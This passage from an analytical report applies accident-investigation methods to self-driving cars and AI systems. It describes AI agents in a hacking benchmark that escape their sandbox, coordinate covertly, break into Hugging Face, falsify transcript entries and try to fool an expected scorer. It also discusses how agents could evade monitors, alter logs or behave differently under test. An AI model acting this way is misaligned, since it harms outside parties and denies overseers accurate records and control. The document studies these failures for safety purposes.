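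The legal outcome in Tempe looks like another example. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The following year a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB also named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety management among the contributing factors.

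But Elish's idea fits only in part, because the operator had real control. She could have braked at any moment, and she chose to stream a programme although company rules banned phones. Uber can be responsible too, because it had given her a task that people do badly, removed the colleague beside her, and built software that relied on her to act but did not alert her. Blaming only the operator is a practical danger as well as a moral one, because her replacement would have had the same job.

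### Later cases: Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, hired by Cruise, investigated with the engineering firm Exponent and found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact. As in Tempe, a wrong classification led to harm because the software followed a rule that would have made sense if the classification had been right.

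Disclosure was a separate problem. Cruise staff showed regulators a video but did not mention the dragging, and internet trouble interrupted the video in some meetings. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

More recent investigations concern Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. NHTSA opened an inquiry after a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). Reuters reported that Waymo recalled its cars in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes that school year (*NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026). But another car passed a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 while children were boarding, and Talk 1370 reported one more on 25 March (*NTSB investigating another event involving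 Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). Koopman concluded that the recall had not fully solved the problem, and expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted roughly two dozen incidents by January, none of which involved a collision. Waymo maintained that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Comparing the two would require knowing how often each encounters a stopped bus, and a count of illegal passes doesn't include that.

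According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the NTSB had video evidence of the January incident, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Investigators reported that a mistake in remote assistance, in which Waymo staff help its cars from a distance, had allowed the car to pass the bus. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet headlined its article *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), but the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) was marked as preliminary and subject to change.

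The agencies also investigated a Waymo car that struck a student near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. The student reported minor injuries. The NTSB had not named a cause when it released its preliminary findings, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. NHTSA was asking whether the car had been cautious enough so close to a school. Investigators can answer much of that question from the car's speed and position, even without learning how its software recognises a child.

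The school bus finding is harder to interpret. A remote worker's mistake on 12 January does not explain the earlier passes unless other workers made similar mistakes. If they did, the NTSB would need to examine the questions they received from the cars, what their screens showed and how long they had to answer.

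## General-purpose AI models and hazard analysis before an accident

Uber's engineers knew what their software was for, so they could ask in advance what would happen if it failed to recognise a pedestrian. But people use the same general-purpose language model to write letters, repair programs and ask about their health, and its developer finds out about many of these uses only after releasing it. Failure mode analysis begins with a list of what each part is supposed to do, and nobody can finish that list for a model with so many uses.

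Between about 2018 and 2023, several researchers asked whether Perrow's theory or high reliability theory could predict how AI would go wrong. From 2023, others applied failure mode analysis and STPA to particular AI systems without waiting for an accident.

### AI on Perrow's chart

Matthijs Maas wrote about "normal AI accidents" in 2018. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) cite him on the danger that companies racing to release AI before their competitors will neglect testing. They add that the systems are opaque, because the inner workings of a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, are hard to understand. A model that works faster than a person also makes more errors in the same time, even if its error rate is the same.

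Bianchi and colleagues classed the AI of the time as complex but not tightly coupled, like a university, because few systems fed the output of one model into another. They expected this to change as companies combined models, and concluded that a normal accident was "only a matter of time", though like Perrow they did not say when it would happen.

Their example of machine translation shows why the chart is hard to use for AI. Older translation programs worked in separate steps, and engineers could check the result of each step before passing it on. A single neural network now does the whole job. It might look simpler on the chart because it has fewer separate parts to interact, but engineers can no longer catch errors between steps.

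They also proposed two factors that Perrow had not included. The first is availability, since anyone can download a model and run it on ordinary hardware, whereas few organisations can build a reactor. The second is incompleteness, meaning that developers release AI that works only up to a certain level of accuracy. They ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80% of the time.

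Availability affects the number of accidents. If a model did serious harm once in 100 million uses, and people used it a billion times a day, it would do so about ten times a day. But neither factor has much to do with normal accidents. A model that gives a wrong answer because it is only 80% accurate has failed without any unforeseen interaction, and Perrow would have called this an ordinary component failure. The two additions therefore make the framework better at describing the risks of AI but less useful as a test of Perrow's theory.

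### A score for a chatbot

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) turned the chart into a scoring scheme. The analyst chooses something that the AI's output affects and rates its coupling and complexity. A table converts the two ratings into a "system accident risk" that runs from low to catastrophic. A second table uses the amount of energy in the system and the "knowledge gap" (how far people's use of a technology has outrun their understanding of it) to estimate the damage. The analyst also records whether people could notice a problem and correct it in time.

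One of their examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users manipulated it into posting hate speech, and Microsoft took it offline for good.

| What the analyst rates | Rating for Tay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling and complexity | Both high | System accident risk: catastrophic |
| Energy and knowledge gap | Low and medium | Low damage, reaching no further than staff and users |
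| Delay before the output takes effect | Seconds | Oversight needed |
| How well engineers can see its internal state | 1 out of 5 | Oversight needed |
| How easily they can correct a failure | 2 out of 5 | Switching it off had no practical cost |

Williams and Yampolskiy recommended that a person check each message before Tay posted it. This would have prevented the accident, but an engineer could have reached the same conclusion from the short delay and poor visibility alone. The score is also confusing because it rates the accident risk as catastrophic and the damage as low, while the accompanying discussion describes both as high.

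Part of the trouble is that researchers define coupling differently. Williams and Yampolskiy define it mainly by how densely the parts are connected, which is closer to Stevens and colleagues' count of paths between program modules than to Perrow's idea. They record time separately, as the delay before an output takes effect. That delay is more useful than the density of connections to an engineer who wants to know whether anyone could have stopped Tay.

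A score also depends on what the analyst can imagine. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated that the most damage a hostile person could do with a robot vacuum cleaner was a few hundred dollars, but added a footnote about a similar robot that became tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed help from paramedics. They scored the potential for escaping control of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as 2 out of 3 with hindsight, but 0 based on what its engineers believed before the mission.

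### High-reliability organisations for AI

Dietterich (2018) argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk work, the people and the AI together should form a high-reliability organisation of the kind the Berkeley group had studied, and that nobody should deploy AI where this is impossible.

Dietterich illustrated the rule with face recognition. Police in South Wales had used it at 15 public events, where it correctly picked out 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants but also raised 2,451 false alarms, so more than 91% of its alarms were wrong. He thought such a force could still be reliable if staff checked every alarm and looked for patterns in the mistakes. But American police were considering the same technology for cameras worn on officers' bodies, and an officer confronting someone who may be armed has no time to check an alarm that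 is probably false. Even with identical software, only the Welsh force has enough slack to use it safely.

This is a better test than a position on Perrow's chart because someone can apply it to a particular use before deployment. But it is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, since the developer may have millions of customers and cannot inspect how each of them works. The customers rarely know much about the model, whereas the reliable organisations La Porte and Consolini studied knew almost everything technical about their equipment.

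Dietterich also wanted AI to adopt some of these organisations' practices. He suggested combining diverse models so that one model's error would matter less, although Kim and colleagues later found that language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. He also suggested that AI should monitor the human team for overconfidence and complacency, and have the power to halt operations. Such monitoring might have helped in Tempe, where nobody reviewed the recordings of the operator, but the power to halt operations would give the AI authority over the people who are supposed to control it.

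### Agents and tighter coupling

All these proposals came before companies widely connected language models to tools. Bianchi and colleagues wrote that AI systems were specialised for individual tasks and could not take on others by themselves, but this was out of date by 2025. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes an agent inside an AI company that plans research, writes code, runs experiments, changes files and browses the web. Other models check its work and can edit it.

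Agents with tools have moved towards tight coupling, much as Bianchi and colleagues predicted. A chatbot's answer does nothing until a person acts on it, and the time that person takes to read it provides slack, whereas an agent can pass its answer straight to a program that deletes a file or sends a message.

How tightly coupled an agent is depends on its permissions. Suppose an agent takes an action every five seconds, or 720 an hour, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one, or 120 an hour. If the agent waits for approval, it works at a sixth of its speed. If it does not wait, five out of six actions go unchecked. Bianchi and colleagues recommended a confirmation screen to keep coupling loose, but a company that bought an agent for its speed has a reason to remove the screen. The same model can therefore be loosely coupled at one company and tightly coupled at another.

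### Two methods on one image generator

In separate interviews, Shalaleh Rismani and other researchers had asked people who manage the social and ethical risks of AI products about safety engineering. Many understood little about the models in their products, and they wanted a more systematic way to look for risks. Kroll and colleagues cite the interviews as evidence that practitioners struggle to connect controls on individual components with hazards of the whole system.

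Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, then tried failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and STPA on text-to-image models. They held workshops with 15 artists who used such models and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated them. They applied each method to three stages: preparing the training data, building the model into a product, and an artist's use of the product. The lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses, or 60 to 72 hours in total.

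Data preparation uses filters to remove, for example, sexual images or text that is not in English. FMEA identified 22 ways the filters could fail, 12 of which had clear social or ethical consequences. Critics of these models had already noticed that a filter might let sexual images through. A less familiar failure is that a filter meant to remove foreign languages might also remove new English words, or words that only some social groups use. The model would then respond poorly when artists from those groups used those words, even though the filter appeared to work.

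STPA starts from losses instead of filters. Rismani and colleagues included losses of creativity, diversity, accessibility, quality and reputation. They drew a control structure with two human controllers, the team responsible for ethical requirements and the product team, and found 22 unsafe control actions. Several repeated problems from the FMEA, including the lost English words. STPA also showed that the ethics team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. The FMEA had missed this because it covered the steps in filtering the data, and nobody had listed communication between the teams as a step.

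For the finished product, the researchers assumed that one program checked the user's words, the model made the picture, and another program checked the picture. FMEA found 14 failures and STPA found 16 unsafe control actions. Some of these problems depended on who was using the product. For example, a filter based on one group's ideas of decency could work well for that group but badly for another, and a single accuracy score would not reveal the failure.

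The researchers did all of this without knowing how the model worked. That is encouraging for opaque software, and it fits the Tempe case, where the NTSB could recommend better safeguards without explaining the labels. However, the results don't show how many problems either method missed, and Rismani and colleagues describe their lists as illustrations, not complete analyses. None of the researchers had ten or more years' experience in safety engineering. The developers and artists supplied information but did not take full part in the analyses, which also left out how the original images were collected. The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other.

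FMEA has a further weakness here because it ranks failures by multiplying three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. A failure that scores 9, 2 and 5 gets 90, and so does a much less severe one that scores 3, 6 and 5. Rismani and colleagues used scales from the car industry, where engineers have long records of broken parts and injuries, but there is no comparable record for artists whose words a filter has removed.

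### A shutdown that comes too late

Mylius applied STPA to a harder problem, an AI agent that may be trying to deceive its developer. He took the scenario from a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In it, an AI company uses the agent for research and gives it access to secret code. Since the company does not know whether it can trust the agent, it relies on several checks, including a weaker model that it trusts, a second copy of the agent, and a human auditor.

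Mylius listed six possible losses, such as stolen intellectual property and damage to the company's reputation. He assumed that someone had already identified 18 hazards, so he did not use STPA to find them. He used it to look for the decisions that could lead to one of these hazards, in which the agent sends sensitive data outside the company.

The "blue team", the developers who run the checks, makes one of those decisions: whether to shut the agent down. Mylius considered four ways in which the shutdown command could be unsafe.

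| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The team does not shut the agent down when it is sending data out |
| Harmful in the circumstances | The team shuts it down when no data has left |
| Badly timed | The team detects an attempt to send data out but delays the shutdown |
| Wrong duration | The agent stays off after the team has investigated and made repairs |

He then asked why a team that had detected the danger would delay. In his scenario, competitors are close behind and the agent is in the middle of important research. The team believes it can safely let the agent finish if it watches more closely. Security staff want to stop the agent but lack the authority to overrule the head of research. Managers also underestimate how harmful a leak would be compared with a delay. The agent keeps running and the data leaks. The company has learned that it can set the shutdown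 rule aside when business requires it, which makes the next delay more likely.

No equipment failed in this scenario. The monitor worked, the alarm reached the right people and the shutdown command was available. A failure mode analysis of the monitor might not have revealed the problem, and a better monitor would not solve it.

Mylius recommends turning such scenarios into safety requirements. Here the company could let security staff stop the agent without anyone's permission, and require a senior manager to give written reasons for restarting it. It should also set a maximum delay for stopping the agent, which the table does not specify. If the secret code takes up 20 gigabytes and the agent's connection can carry 100 megabytes a second, the agent could copy everything in 200 seconds. The company could not hold a meeting in that time, so it would need an automatic pause or a much slower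 connection. STPA identifies the delay as dangerous, but the company also needs to measure coupling in Perrow's sense, in seconds, to know how much delay it can allow.

Mylius reports that the analysis made explicit several causes that the original safety case had not covered. This is weak evidence for STPA, because the safety case was a sketch that its writers had not meant to be complete. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could find these causes. His analysis covers only the period after deployment, not earlier testing, and leaves out protections that a real company might have, such as isolating the agent from other computers.

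In a trial at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to find defects that would likely have caused at least four major incidents. Mylius cites this trial in response to developers who may object that STPA takes too long. He also suggests that language models could do some of the work, since STPA breaks it into small, well-defined tasks. This might save time, but a model that shares the agent's blind spots may miss the same scenarios.

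When Mylius wrote, the leading AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but described no systematic method. A company may have been using one without publishing it. If none of them was, they were relying on experts to remember every important danger, a reliance that methods like STPA are meant to avoid.

### Old lessons and a new difficulty

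Kroll and colleagues think the neglect of such methods comes from a mistaken belief that AI is too new for traditional ideas of safety. They argue that surprising behaviour is common in complex software and does not by itself show that a system has new abilities. In their view, the AI industry is repeating six mistakes that contributed to earlier disasters:

- Organisations underestimate risk. The developers of a tool for allocating health care worried about bias, but used past spending as their measure of need. The tool underestimated the needs of Black patients, because less money is spent on their care for equivalent conditions.
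- Incentives reward growth. Safety reviewers at AI companies may have no power to stop a release.
- Permanent haste uses up safety margins. Companies that believe they are in a race release early versions on which other people soon depend.
- Staff learn not to report bad news. At Silicon Valley Bank, a stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, so the risk department changed the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later.
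- Companies treat safe components as proof of a safe system, for example when they rely on a filter or on a model's test scores.
- Designers leave hard decisions to users and blame them afterwards. A nurse may take the blame for failing to catch a chatbot's dangerous advice about a medicine.

Much of this fits Mylius's scenario, in which haste, incentives and weak authority delay a shutdown. Kroll and colleagues also offer a practical remedy. Large internet companies often give a service an "error budget", a limit on how much it may fail. A service that must work 99.9% of the time, for instance, may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once the service has used up its budget, its developers postpone new features. Managers can usually overrule this, but the company discourages them from doing so. An AI company could similarly agree in advance which alarms will stop an agent, so that staff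 do not have to argue for stopping it during an emergency.

The six lessons are plausible, but the evidence for them comes mainly from organisations that had disasters. Kroll and colleagues do not count the many companies that are always in a hurry and never have a disaster. Rismani's study of image generators supports the lessons but is not fully independent, because Andrew Smart of Google co-wrote both that study and the paper on the six lessons.

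Someone could accept all six lessons and Leveson's model and still think that AI differs in an important way. In the usual control structure, each layer sends commands down and receives feedback from below. A reactor can give its operators misleading feedback, but it cannot look for ways to mislead them. A capable AI agent might act on any of the layers above it, because someone told it to or because it has acquired a goal its developers did not intend. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four things that a controller needs in Leveson's model, and an agent could interfere with each.

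| What the controller needs | Ordinary failure | Interference by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A clear goal | Managers put speed before safety | The agent's arguments persuade them to relax a rule |
| The ability to act | The shutdown command does not work | Copies of the agent run on computers the company does not control |
| The ability to observe | A fault loses part of the log | The agent alters the log |
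| An accurate model of the system | An assumption goes out of date | The agent behaves differently during tests |

On this view, people would more likely lose control of AI through a series of steps than in a single moment. If AI takes over more of a company's research, fewer people would be there to notice a problem or report it to outsiders. Weaker oversight gives the agent more freedom, which it may use to weaken oversight further. Developers would need to borrow from computer security, which assumes an intelligent opponent, as well as from safety engineering.

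People and companies have always influenced whoever or whatever was supposed to control them, and Kroll and colleagues give examples. Boeing persuaded regulators that a flight control system was safe in the 737 MAX because it had worked in a military aircraft, although the two versions differed in important ways. Silicon Valley Bank altered the model that was producing warnings. Following Leveson, Kroll and colleagues also argue that bad decisions cause accidents only when the system's structure allows them to. An AI agent cannot alter a log it has no access to, so a designer can remove that hazard without determining the agent's goals.

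Designers do not know everything an agent can reach, and a capable agent can keep looking for connections they may have overlooked. Suppose an agent has to get past two independent monitors, each of which misses one attempt in 100. A single attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. An agent that makes 1,000 separate attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and a higher chance if it learns from each failure.

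But almost every failed attempt in this example sets off an alarm. If the company stops the agent at the first alarm, the chance of a theft stays close to one in 10,000, but if it delays because of commercial pressure, the agent gets its other 999 attempts. The company needs to account for both the agent's persistence, which is fairly new, and commercial pressure, which is one of Kroll and colleagues' old lessons.

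STPA can represent this kind of interference to some extent. In another of Mylius's scenarios, the agent persuades the human auditor to approve work that the auditor would normally find suspicious. To model this, the analyst only has to draw a connection from the agent to the auditor and consider what might pass through it. But thinking of the connection is harder than listing the ways a valve may stick, because an agent may find a route that no analyst would have drawn.

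Kroll and colleagues therefore make a sound case about how AI companies should run themselves, but go too far in rejecting questions about risk "from AI". They are right that a model does harm only as part of a larger system, but it can still change the other parts on purpose. They leave open whether Leveson's method needs to change for software that learns from examples, and they warn that a detailed analysis can make people mistake a good diagram for a safe system. That warning is especially important if the agent can change the system after the analyst has drawn it.

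AI may also strengthen the layers of control. It could help a regulator read company reports, trace where a false claim came from, or check an agent's log against other records. This helps less if the AI doing the checking makes the same mistakes as the agent.

### Harm without a single event

Everything so far assumes that there will be an incident to investigate, such as a data theft or an offensive message. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has described a kind of catastrophe that might happen without one. She distinguishes "decisive" risk, in which AI causes a disaster through one overwhelming event, from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until it can no longer withstand a shock it would once have survived. These harms may come from largely unrelated systems, such as programs that spread false news, help criminals or displace workers.

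Such a slow process would still count as an accident, but an investigator would struggle to decide when it began. Each harm might be too small to prompt an inquiry, and the organisations involved might not share data or a regulator. Slack between the systems could also hide the problem, as it obscured the warnings before Three Mile Island.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows on a smaller scale how such harm can build up. Dobbe reports that the authorities, helped by an automated risk classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell into debt, and some lost their homes. Families were harmed one at a time, and each accusation could look like an ordinary administrative decision. Dobbe argues that the government should have included the effect of a false accusation on a family in its model of what it was controlling. The case supports the idea that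 harm can accumulate unnoticed better than it supports Kasirzadeh's prediction of catastrophe, because Dutch society did not collapse.

People repair harm, so it does not always accumulate. If a society suffers two units of new harm a year and repairs 20% of the existing total each year, the total levels off at 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 units. If it repairs only 5% a year, the total rises towards 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units with the same amount of new harm. Accumulative risk is therefore most serious when the harms also damage the courts, newspapers and public agencies that would correct them.

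Parts of the repair rate are easier to observe than the total harm to a society, which no one can measure in units like these. A government could record how long falsely accused families wait for a correction and how many wait more than a year. If the delay keeps growing, officials have a reason to investigate even if no single case looks like a disaster.

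## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and the investigation of AI agents

Mylius described a hypothetical company that detects a danger and lets its agent carry on. Something similar happened at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 27 June 2026, its staff looked into an alarm about AI agents in a security test and advised that the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents in another run of the same test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

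The investigators had a record of the agents' reasoning, written out as the agents worked, which the NTSB lacked in Tempe. But the investigators had no legal power to demand anything, and OpenAI decided which dates they could examine.

### The incident

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. The agents were supposed to work in environments cut off from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. A smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

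From 8 July, agents got around the controls, reached the internet and began leaving messages for each other on a message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to some systems and downloaded four private collections of code. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack.

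Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems three days later and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

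Many of the test's tasks seem to have been impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be beaten with the intended flaw. If that is right, models must have passed at least about 70 tasks in a way the creators did not intend.

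According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents worked out within hours how to calculate the flags. But their messages show that they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags. Instead, they spent days on ways to fool the check they expected, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

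### Three investigators and six days

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They agreed with OpenAI on a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days on its premises between 29 July and 16 August. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

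OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement ruled out several subjects:

- messages that agents had left for each other during training since May
- the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- attacks on targets other than Hugging Face
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its response and its planned repairs worked

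The investigators published a 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. They say they marked every removal that mattered to their conclusions. One marked removal concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which would be particularly useful to know when looking for causes.

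Wijk and colleagues also admit that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage the next company from inviting outsiders in. They write that such concerns "impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell which passages these concerns affected.

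### Records the agents could change

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. To see how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely agent for six more. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board that week.

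The records had other gaps. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the service that held an earlier message board, which erased the messages. It copied the later board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator control over the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try and fail to delete messages, but could not examine what happened on 19 July. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.

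Agents had created false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. In these entries, the recorded command or its result differed from what had happened. The false entries that investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise. More skilful ones would be harder to find, so 7% is a minimum.

OpenAI states in its report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but the investigators found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both could be true if the monitors read logs other than these transcripts, but neither report explains the discrepancy. The discrepancy matters because OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident relies heavily on monitoring.

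No one could read all the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although it was one of the two models in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it as routine diagnostics, but GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that the label was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol also reported nonexistent differences between two sets of data. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have detected any.

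This is the shared-error problem that Kim and colleagues found when one model judges another. Having a different company's model read a sample would have been a useful, if imperfect, check.

### How the account changed

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and later 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators suspected that this selection missed most of the activity. OpenAI repeated their analysis and estimated that the selection contained only about 30% of the activity. On the third visit, the company provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for use of the message board.

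The investigators discovered the false entries only during that visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have published nothing about the false entries. They had also mistaken a name that appeared throughout the messages for a project phase, when it belonged to an agent that was assigning work to hundreds of others.

The account of the agents' motive changed too. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. In August, OpenAI still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

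The evidence partly supports each account. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 of them and interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30, but the investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. The agents' main motive affects what a company should fix, because hiding the test's answers would do little to stop an agent that is looking for information about the scorer.

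OpenAI corrected its public account in dated updates to a notice it first posted on 21 July. The changes Dubach lists in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* include OpenAI's statements that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services and that its forthcoming model, Astra, was not involved. The technical report later disclosed that a different model from Astra's family had regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems on 19 July. Dubach defends such changes because a dated correction preserves a record of what the company knew at each stage.

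### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it acts, gives an investigator something close to a record of the agent's process model, in Leveson's sense. In this case, it revealed the mistaken assumption about the scorer, which would have been hard to infer from the agents' actions alone.

The agents' written reasoning has some advantages over an interview as evidence. Like a cockpit voice recording, it dates from before they knew how things would turn out, whereas the lead pilot in the Black Hawk shootdown changed his story within nine days. The agents also had little apparent reason to make their reasoning look respectable. They showed concern that a scorer would read their actions, but hardly any that it would read their reasoning. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write in their reasoning, because doing so could teach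 them to write acceptable reasons for unacceptable actions.

Investigators can also use the text to distinguish agents whose actions look alike. One agent wrote that the attack was outside its assignment but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Another called the activity malicious and did not take part. Without the text, an investigator might have assumed that the second agent had never come across the attack.

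But an agent's written reasoning may not contain the real cause of an action, because a model can act on influences that it does not write down. Many agents gave only a vague account of how attacking Hugging Face would help. One of the main coordinators, for example, wrote that it might find other agents' logs and help the "broader ecosystem". OpenAI's review of the research model's training may explain more. In some tasks, the model had earned a reward after exploiting parts of its environment that it was not supposed to touch, and this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs. OpenAI has not shown that the rewards caused the increase, but an agent could hardly have reported any influence they had in its reasoning, because it does not remember its training as a series of events.

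Omissions from the text are harder to interpret. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered warning a person, and none that did. The agents' actions support the second finding, since nobody received a warning. The investigators also found little reasoning about deceiving people, as opposed to deceiving automatic checks, but this result is reliable only if the agents wrote such thoughts down and GPT-5.6 Sol recognised them.

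Investigators can test a doubtful explanation by running the model again under changed conditions, such as giving it only solvable tasks. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because OpenAI had shut down the research model and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. A later partial replication could not restore that model to its original setting either. An investigator can learn from the written reasoning what an agent was working on and what it assumed, but needs experiments to learn why it acted as it did.

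### Isolated agents and a shared service

The agents were supposed to be uncoupled, so that nothing one did would affect another. Once they could exchange messages, they became loosely coupled by Orton and Weick's definition, because each kept its own task but responded to the others.

The agents became tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. At about 4:40 a.m. on 11 July, one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. By 6:00, the number of agents taking part was rising fast, and it eventually exceeded 90% of those on the board. Eight days later, OpenAI received the alert that led to the incident's discovery. The agents had some slack of their own, including rules for holding or vetoing a risky step, but people who did not know about it could not use it. One agent gave others about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead.

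OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag dangerous behaviour. Staff should then pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 11 July, 80 minutes passed between the discovery and the rush to join, so the new one-hour limit would have been just short enough if the monitors had flagged the discovery at once.

Several barriers also had a common cause of failure. Agents obtained software through one shared internal service, which also held much of the evidence. The separation between agents and the block on internet access both depended on that service being secure. After an outage in early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service. It closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day, which illustrates the familiar weakness of stopping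 at a root cause. OpenAI has since removed the service from that research environment and concluded that its controls must be independent of one another.

OpenAI also tested the safeguards it had not been using. When it gave the models the instructions it uses in its commercial products, their tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. A similar drop among the 700 agents in the attack would still have left about seven taking part, and a single agent found the weakness that hundreds then used. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An alert might not have stopped the attack, however, because staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue.

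OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is close to Perrow's idea of a normal accident. The objection Hopkins raised about Three Mile Island applies here too. Agents had been leaving messages for each other since May, and an OpenAI team noticed this around 26 May. The alarm on 27 June and the outage on 4 July followed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated the missed warnings as the main news in OpenAI's report. Staff had already seen agents communicate and get past the controls, although the exact combination of causes may have been hard to predict.

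### What CAST would still ask

Leveson's CAST method requires an explanation of why each decision seemed reasonable to whoever made it. Wijk and colleagues provide this for many of the agents. OpenAI gives the dates of its staff's decisions but few of the reasons. A CAST analyst would still want to know:

- Whom did the team that saw the message board in May tell about it?
- What did the on-call staff know on 27 June, and could they have stopped the test on their own authority?
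- Why did the leaders responsible for incident response not understand the significance of the message board in early July?
- Who approved the restart on 7 July, and what would a longer pause have delayed?
- Why did the test still include tasks that its creators thought were impossible?

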